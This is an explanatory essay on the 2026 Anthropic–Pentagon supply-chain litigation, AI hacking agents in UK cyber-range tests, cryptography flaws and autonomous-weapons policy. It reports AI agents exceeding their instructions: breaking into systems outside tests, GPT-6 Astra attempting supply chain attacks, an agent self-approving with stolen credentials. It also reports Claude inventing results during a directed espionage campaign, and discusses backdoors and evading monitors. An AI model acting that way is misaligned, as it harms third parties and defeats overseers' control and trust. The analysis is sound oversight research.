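US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. The terms of use for Claude Gov prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not at first see these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

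That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

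Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label the same day and made it formal on March 3. He relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently, so Anthropic sued both in a federal district court in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

### What the Pentagon alleged

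The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors and "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

One of Michael's examples was a question an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Its chief executive,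 Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Officers in a fast-moving operation would hardly have time to wait for a company to answer the phone, so the Pentagon had good reason to reject such a rule. But the rule would have existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so Claude would have kept running even if the Pentagon had not called.

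### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, described the company's limited control over the model it supplies in a declaration that the government did not rebut. After Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

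Anthropic therefore had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the limits. If an officer had used Claude Gov for something the contract ruled out, the model might have refused because of its training, but nothing would have alerted Anthropic.

The government gradually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. At a hearing in March, it conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update Claude on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. On March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

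The government itself carried out the shutdowns recorded in the case. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, presumably because it had come to depend on them. A customer can usually switch off a model on its own network, but it may not have a replacement ready.

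### The risk in the next version

By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude. Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" The court replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber."

The court was right that a developer can make a model refuse a task without being connected to it while it runs, because the developer can train the refusal into it beforehand. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The record contains no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The agency's experience shows that a model's built-in limits can obstruct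 legitimate work, and that the customer may need the developer's help to remove them.

Testing should catch a new version that often refuses orders, but it could easily miss a rare fault. Suppose that a model fails on one request in 100,000, and testers try 10,000 typical requests. The chance that they see no failure is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90%. If the military then made a million requests, it would run into the fault about ten times. A saboteur could make the fault even harder to find by tying it to circumstances that testers were unlikely to try.

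But every developer's model carries this risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, noted that many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. She also found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would be inadequate.

In the government's view, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Government lawyers cited Anthropic's "hostile" public statements and its question about the operation. But openly refusing a contract term is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its product. Michael's email to Anthropic the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, also suggests that he did not expect sabotage.

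The Pentagon's case is better as an argument about reliability. A commander might reasonably hesitate to depend on a model whose maker objects to some of its lawful uses, even if nobody expects sabotage. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

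### Two rulings on two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no articulable reason to expect Anthropic to do either. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology industry association, the majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a company can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. The majority said it had no reason to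 doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

The appeals court therefore upheld the exclusion without finding that Anthropic could reach a running model or planned to sabotage one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Both rulings remain in effect, so only one of the two designations stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

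Civil liberties groups mostly supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting the company from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one, so not everyone with military experience shared the Pentagon's view.

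Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said the attempts to blacklist Anthropic went far beyond the least restrictive option "even if there are security concerns", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's argument for a clean break because examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain.

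### OpenAI's terms for classified use

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions.

OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centers and not on weapons or the devices soldiers carry. It also runs the models' safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden. OpenAI says that running and updating these classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances will work with the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". OpenAI could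 also terminate the contract if the government broke its terms.

| Question | Claude Gov, according to the court record | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer check how the military uses the model? | No | Yes, at least through classifiers |
| Who controls the safeguards? | Anthropic trains some into the model; the added monitor cannot intervene | OpenAI runs them and can update them |
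| Can the developer change anything after delivery? | Only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first | It can update the classifiers |
| Do the developer's staff stay involved? | They respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers do |

OpenAI argues that these arrangements make its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's were. The court record supports this, since Anthropic could not have seen a violation. But OpenAI does not say whether its classifiers can block a request or only flag it. If they can block requests, OpenAI could interrupt the military's work during an operation, which is what Michael feared from Anthropic. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to rely on the contract to stop any violation they flag.

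The Pentagon accepted OpenAI, which had more continuing access, and excluded Anthropic, which had less. This suggests that access did not decide the matter. OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording, so the Pentagon may have expected fewer disputes with it. OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labeled a supply chain risk.

OpenAI also says that cloud deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. A weapon does need an onboard model if it has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications, but one with a working connection could in principle take directions from a model in a distant data center. The contract has to cover that case, but it bars OpenAI's models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

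### Keeping or cutting the developer's access

A developer's access to a model depends on who operates the model and the software around it. Cloud deployment alone does not give the developer access. Claude Gov also runs with the help of cloud providers, yet Anthropic cannot access it. A developer would have the least access to a copy on the military's own isolated computers.

A developer with continuing access can fix some faults quickly. If a classifier mistakes a field hospital's questions about nerve gas for an attempt to make a weapon, a developer that runs the classifier might correct the error the same day, whereas a refusal trained into an isolated model could last until the next version arrives. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that the Pentagon needs AI systems that can be modified and upgraded after delivery.

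The same access makes the developer's network part of the military's attack surface. An intruder in that network might learn what the military was asking the model, or tamper with the safeguards for every unit that used it. In 2016, intruders reached South Korea's military network through its antivirus supplier. Neither the California court's order nor OpenAI's statement describes such an intrusion at an AI company.

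Cutting the developer's access prevents an intruder from exploiting it, but the intruder could still target the people who run the servers. It also ends the developer's monitoring, which is a check on the government, unlike a launch code or destruct link, which helps a government control its own weapons. If only the military can see how it uses a model, nobody outside can tell whether it is keeping to limits on surveillance.

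Some of that checking needs no network connection. An inspector with a security clearance could visit the site and read the records, much as a second person watches anyone who handles a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon could also send Claude Gov's risk scores to Anthropic over a one-way link, which would show possible violations without letting the company change anything. The scores might reveal something about current operations, so the Pentagon might prefer to send only monthly totals, but Anthropic would then learn of a violation too late to prevent it.

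The military can continue to test each new version of a model before installing it, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. Anthropic's arrangement already included such tests. Testing delays urgent fixes, but it prevents the developer, or an intruder in the developer's network, from changing the model overnight. The old version would also keep working if the developer refused to supply another, although it would gradually go out of date.

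## AI agents in simulated and real network attacks

The Pentagon feared that a developer might tamper with a model on a military network. An AI agent can also attack a network itself, either because someone directs it to or because it goes beyond its instructions. In April 2026, an agent completed a British government test of an entire network attack for the first time. By December, agents were reliably taking over a much better protected network. The tests used simulated companies, and the real intrusions made public so far hit companies and civilian government bodies. No public findings from these tests or intrusions involve a weapon or a military command network.

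### Measuring an attack by its steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests cover a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. A real attack takes dozens of steps on several computers, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack from beginning to end.

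One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Counting completed steps distinguishes an agent that gets through 20 from one that gets through two, although both would fail under pass-or-fail scoring.

It also helps explain why success can arrive suddenly. Suppose that an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step and cannot retry. Its chance of completing all 32 is

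0.95³² ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. If its chance on each step rises to 99%, its chance of completing the whole attack rises to about 72%. Real agents can retry, so this exaggerates the difficulty, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

AISI's other measure is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year.

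Two newer models then beat both trends. AISI could no longer measure them well because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and one of the models completed all six every time.

### Results on the ranges

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial part. A later version of Mythos Preview finished both ranges.

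These networks were small and weakly defended. Nobody was monitoring them, and the agent started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, without the weak path that its earlier ranges had included for models to find. AISI wanted to see whether a model could discover its own way through, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with help from a security company, and that the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

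| Range | Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |
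| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its true success rate may be lower than 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty. Even 78% would be far above what any model had achieved in April on a much easier network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

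*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test still favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the models refuse such work. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to alarms. One standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence about what an agent can do inside a network than about how it would get in.

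Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker.

AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, was more reserved, reporting that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The findings are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the evaluators used different targets. Irregular also found that the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, almost the same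 as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests AISI's results would have been less impressive if someone had been watching the network.

When the models' safeguards are on, they block many requests for hacking help. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

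An attacker can avoid these controls by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that such models' safety measures were largely ineffective, according to The Decoder. A full-length test on a cyber range cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the Anthropic model. The extra attempts help most against a network where failed attempts go unnoticed.

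### Intrusions that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

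People chose the campaign's targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking at a network to breaking into it. This oversight served the attackers, and it took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At ten minutes of attention for every four hours of work, one person could in theory supervise 24 agents.

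Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because the operators had to check everything it reported. A military that used agents to sabotage an enemy's missiles would have a worse problem, because it could hardly check whether the sabotage had worked without revealing the operation.

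Anthropic is the only public source for most of these details, and it can see only how people use its own models. It had some reason to emphasize both the power of its product and its skill in catching the hackers. But it also disclosed that hackers had deceived its model into helping them, which was embarrassing. It banned the accounts during a ten-day investigation and warned the affected organizations.

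In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says they expect AI to transform both attack and defense and adds, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies urged organizations to question whether each system needs an outside connection, isolate those that do not, and use AI to monitor unusual behavior. They were addressing business leaders, but their advice combines isolation and monitoring, as the guidance for industrial equipment does.

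*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of November 3, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be accurate if some attackers were using agents for work they had previously done by hand.

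The NCSC's finding fits the 2025 campaign, in which the hackers relied mostly on existing tools. So far, agents have mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. This endangers an organization with poor passwords more than one whose defenses already stop such attacks. Zero Energy suggests that even the better-defended organization may not stay safe for long. After that result, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

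### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Some agents have reached real systems without any attacker directing them. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems outside the tests. In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed passwords. The testers presumably wanted to measure the models' hacking ability without any outside systems being hacked.

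Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra also went beyond the limits of its assignments in independent tests. It attempted supply chain attacks against open-source maintainers. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on.

Even rare overreach would matter to a military that used agents heavily. If agents exceeded their instructions in one task out of 1,000, a military that gave them 10,000 tasks a year would see about ten incidents annually. It could forbid particular acts, but it could not anticipate every way an agent might overreach.

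The usual defenses against attackers do little to stop an authorized AI agent from exceeding its instructions. Banning malicious accounts does not help if the user is honest, and a strong outer defense does not help if the agent already has permission to be inside. An agent that maintains a command network may have a valid login and a good reason to read its files, but it could also start changing settings that nobody asked it to touch.

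Ditz and colleagues considered an agent that obtains an overseer's credentials and approves its own actions. None of these evaluations shows an agent doing that on a weapons network, but they make it reasonable to plan for. The owner can limit which computers an agent can reach, keep its activity log where the agent cannot alter it, and require a person to approve consequential actions. All three are forms of oversight, and the last two need a connection to someone the agent does not control.

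### Cryptography and forged orders

A secure destruct link or kill switch relies on authentication, which lets a weapon confirm that an order is genuine. In Frankel's design, the missile and the control center share a secret code. Many modern systems instead use digital signatures, where the sender signs a message with a private key and the receiver checks it with a public key that need not be secret. An enemy who captures a receiver therefore cannot use it to sign orders, but could forge them if someone found a quick way to solve the mathematical problem that protects the private key.

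On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

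They named no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let someone forge a signature, read an encrypted message or only reduce the computation needed to do either. For example, if forging a signature should take 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer that performed a trillion steps a second would need about 10 billion billion years. If a weakness reduced the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, the same computer would need about seven months. That would be too slow to forge an order during a battle if the keys changed every week, but fast enough if a weapon kept the same key for years.

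US agencies had announced the discoveries three days before the companies did. The National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other agencies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The agency's wording could cover military systems, but the public accounts do not identify any weapon or command link that uses the affected cryptography.

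A flaw in a widely used algorithm would be a single point of failure, because someone who can break the algorithm might forge orders for every weapon that relies on it, without stealing anything or bribing anyone. An intruder with one stolen key can forge orders only for the weapons that accept that key. Splitting codes among several sites, as Frankel proposed, would not protect against a broken algorithm. His one-time pad would hold up better, because a random key used only once leaves no mathematical problem to solve, though spies could still copy the key.

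Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. Withholding the methods gives everyone else more time to convert, but the two companies note that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. Weapons will probably take longer to convert than company servers. A receiver inside a missile may need new hardware, which major weapons programs can take more than a decade to deliver.

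The delay affects forged orders and recorded messages differently. A forged order in the old format is useless once a weapon has a new receiver. But an enemy who recorded encrypted messages years earlier could still read them after learning to break the code, so replacing the equipment cannot protect secrets already sent over the link.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The skills that let an agent break into software also help the software's owner repair it. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Anthropic also used Claude to analyze the records of the 2025 campaign.

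A fix protects a system only after someone installs it, and its release can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose that a system receives updates every 90 days, that fixes come out at random times, and that attackers need *t* days after a fix appears to work out how to use the flaw. The average exposure for each flaw is

(90 − *t*)² / (2 × 90) days.

If attackers need 30 days, the system is exposed for an average of 20 days. If AI agents reduce that to two days, the average rises to 43 days. Updating every 21 days would lower the average to about nine days, even against the faster attackers.

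Patching weapons software is difficult because testing a single fix can take months, and a rush of AI-discovered fixes would add to the testing. The military might therefore be among the last to benefit from better software, while facing attackers who already use better tools.

Machine-checked proofs could reduce the need for fixes. In such a proof, a computer checks every logical step of an argument that a program has some property, such as never accepting a command without a valid code. The proof covers every possible message, while testing can try only some of them. This would be valuable for a small, critical program, such as the one that receives commands in a destruct link. But the proof would not stop a spy from stealing a valid code, and it would not cover a loose circuit card or a property that nobody thought to state. It would also assume that the cryptography is sound.

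David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that AI still favors attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent that fails can usually try again, while a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a server may do as much harm as an intruder. The Army accepted some of this risk when it let monitoring tools on its new command network quarantine applications automatically.

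The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between networks. An owner who can examine software before attackers do and repair it quickly has an advantage, because fixing a flaw everywhere removes it permanently. Finding flaws faster is of almost no use to an owner who has old equipment, no spare parts and a manufacturer that has stopped issuing fixes.

### Dubber and Lazar on military cyber agents

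In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that governments may lose control of the AI agents they build to attack others. They think that AI safety researchers have concentrated on superintelligence and military ethicists on physical "killer robots", so both have neglected this danger.

Dubber and Lazar begin their argument with feasibility, going through the stages of a network attack. They find AI tools that can already do, or nearly do, every stage but the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. They acknowledge that there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and that combining the tools reliably remained a problem. The 2026 tests strengthen this part of their case considerably, because on Zero Energy, agents given only a goal carried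 out the whole attack themselves.

Dubber and Lazar argue that governments have strong reasons to build such agents and aim them at infrastructure. Threatening another country's power or water can be a way to coerce it, especially for a state that cannot afford nuclear weapons. A government might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut off its communications. They expect competition to push governments into deploying agents before testing them properly.

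A government that wants a dead hand also has reasons to hesitate. If the agent can receive a stop command, an enemy might forge one and disarm it. If it can't, the government couldn't call it back after a false alarm. SAC faced a similar choice over links that would let it destroy its own missiles in flight, and it preferred missiles that nobody could stop. A missile lands within about half an hour, but a cyber agent could keep operating for months.

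Dubber and Lazar think the third step makes the danger catastrophic. A rogue tank runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can copy itself. They imagine an agent spread in pieces across many computers, so that defenders who removed some pieces could never be sure they had found the rest.

This is the least supported step. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a large model over scattered, unreliable computers would be slow, but they call the obstacles engineering problems that well-resourced states could overcome within a few years. To the objection that such agents would be too fragile, they reply that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. Those worms are good evidence that simple code can spread and do great harm, but they were only a few hundred kilobytes each, which makes them weak evidence that a model many thousands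 of times larger could do the same.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that such a large program would be easy to notice by pointing out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from major companies without prompt detection. The South Korean breach, in which intruders took 235 gigabytes of military data, supports their point. Still, stealing data once is easier to hide than running a model continuously, which uses computing power that someone is paying for.

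They doubt that a treaty would help, because software spreads easily and a government could not prove what attack tools it has without making them useless. They recommend keeping these agents away from proxy groups, researching ways to detect and disable them, dividing networks into separate sections, and keeping manual controls for power and water. They acknowledge that most of this advice is old. It is worth following even if the third step of their argument is wrong, since manual controls, for example, also help against ordinary hackers and equipment failures.

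Dubber and Lazar describe an indirect connection between agents and weapons. Military bases depend on civilian power, and a government that lost electricity over a large area during a crisis might take the outage for the start of a war. Dubber and Lazar do not predict that agents will seize nuclear weapons. They regard that danger as well understood and note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI away from launch authority.

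### What would have to hold on a military network

An agent would first have to get into the network and stay in contact. On the ranges, it started with a connection. If a military network is truly isolated, the attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or an infected disk. Most of the strongest models run in large data centers, and an agent that depends on one cannot reach it across an air gap. The attacker would have to send in a smaller model that could work alone, or a prewritten fixed program, which would lose much of the adaptability that made the agents successful. A network like the Army's new one, with radios, satellites and software from more than 60 vendors, offers more ways in than an isolated bunker.

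The agent would also have to escape notice or finish before anyone responded. Zero Energy had no one to respond, and Irregular's evasion results suggest that this matters. An agent that runs many experiments to understand a system will probably set off alarms, but these protect the system only if its owner acts on them. The Pentagon's testers worked undetected in one weapon system for several weeks. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would provide much better evidence.

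The agent would also have to understand equipment it had never seen. The ranges imitate company networks running common commercial software, which models have presumably learned a lot about. Lindsay thought specialized technology was one of the main protections for NC3. The agents on Zero Energy built their own tools and investigated unfamiliar problems, so this protection is weaker than it was when he wrote. But those agents could experiment freely. On a real command network, a mistake might crash something and expose the intrusion, and the attacker could not reset the network and start again.

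Finally, an AI that took over computers would need them to control something important, such as weapons. In Zero Energy, the goal was administrator access to one part of the network. Launching a missile also requires people's agreement and codes that are not on the crews' computers. Cooling Tower came closer because it included industrial equipment, but it was also a simulation without defenders, and the best model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

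An agent would have to meet all four requirements. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently, it would meet all four about 41% of the time. With a 30% chance of each, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Nobody outside government has the evidence to say which figure is closer for any particular network, and the answer could change when a new model is released or a connection is badly configured.

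An intruder who only wants to stop a system from working, or to make its owner distrust it, can do without much of this. In 2010, a loose card accidentally jammed a shared line, so causing that kind of failure does not require an understanding of missiles. An agent that disrupted a logistics network such as the F-35's could keep some jets on the ground without launch codes or control of an aircraft.

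## Central control of autonomous weapons

An intruder in a network that commands autonomous weapons might be able to use the weapons, because they need no crew to carry out an order. This goes beyond the disruption possible through a logistics network, where an intruder can keep aircraft on the ground. US policy requires human judgment over autonomous weapons but not a live connection to each one, and militaries have a reason to do without that connection because enemies can jam it. As weapons need fewer people to operate them, a few officers or a single computer system could also end up controlling a large force.

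### What US policy requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular tank is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it, whereas a drone that circles over a valley looking for any tank to attack is autonomous.

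Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The service adds that human judgment means involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander with good reason to think that only enemy tanks are in the valley might therefore meet the requirement by sending the drone over it for an hour, without seeing any of the tanks. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive leaves unclear what level is appropriate and who decides.

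The directive also does not require every autonomous weapon to be "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Every weapon it covers must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. A weapon could follow that last rule with an onboard clock and map, and the directive does not require a radio link that works throughout an attack.

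The directive does treat interference as a serious danger. It lists jamming, cyberattack and supply-chain tampering among the possible causes of failure, and it requires designers to match a weapon's protection to the harm an unauthorized person could do with it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency. The directive excludes autonomous cyber weapons, so it would not cover the military hacking agents that worry Dubber and Lazar.

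On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. In late July, the online law and policy journal Just Security described the update as pending, and no revision appears to have been published by early December. The defense secretary must tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of one before the public does.

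The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI systems, meaning that someone can monitor and correct what they do. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. These aims can conflict, like the two halves of the always/never requirement, because an adversary might be able to break in through the connection used to correct a weapon.

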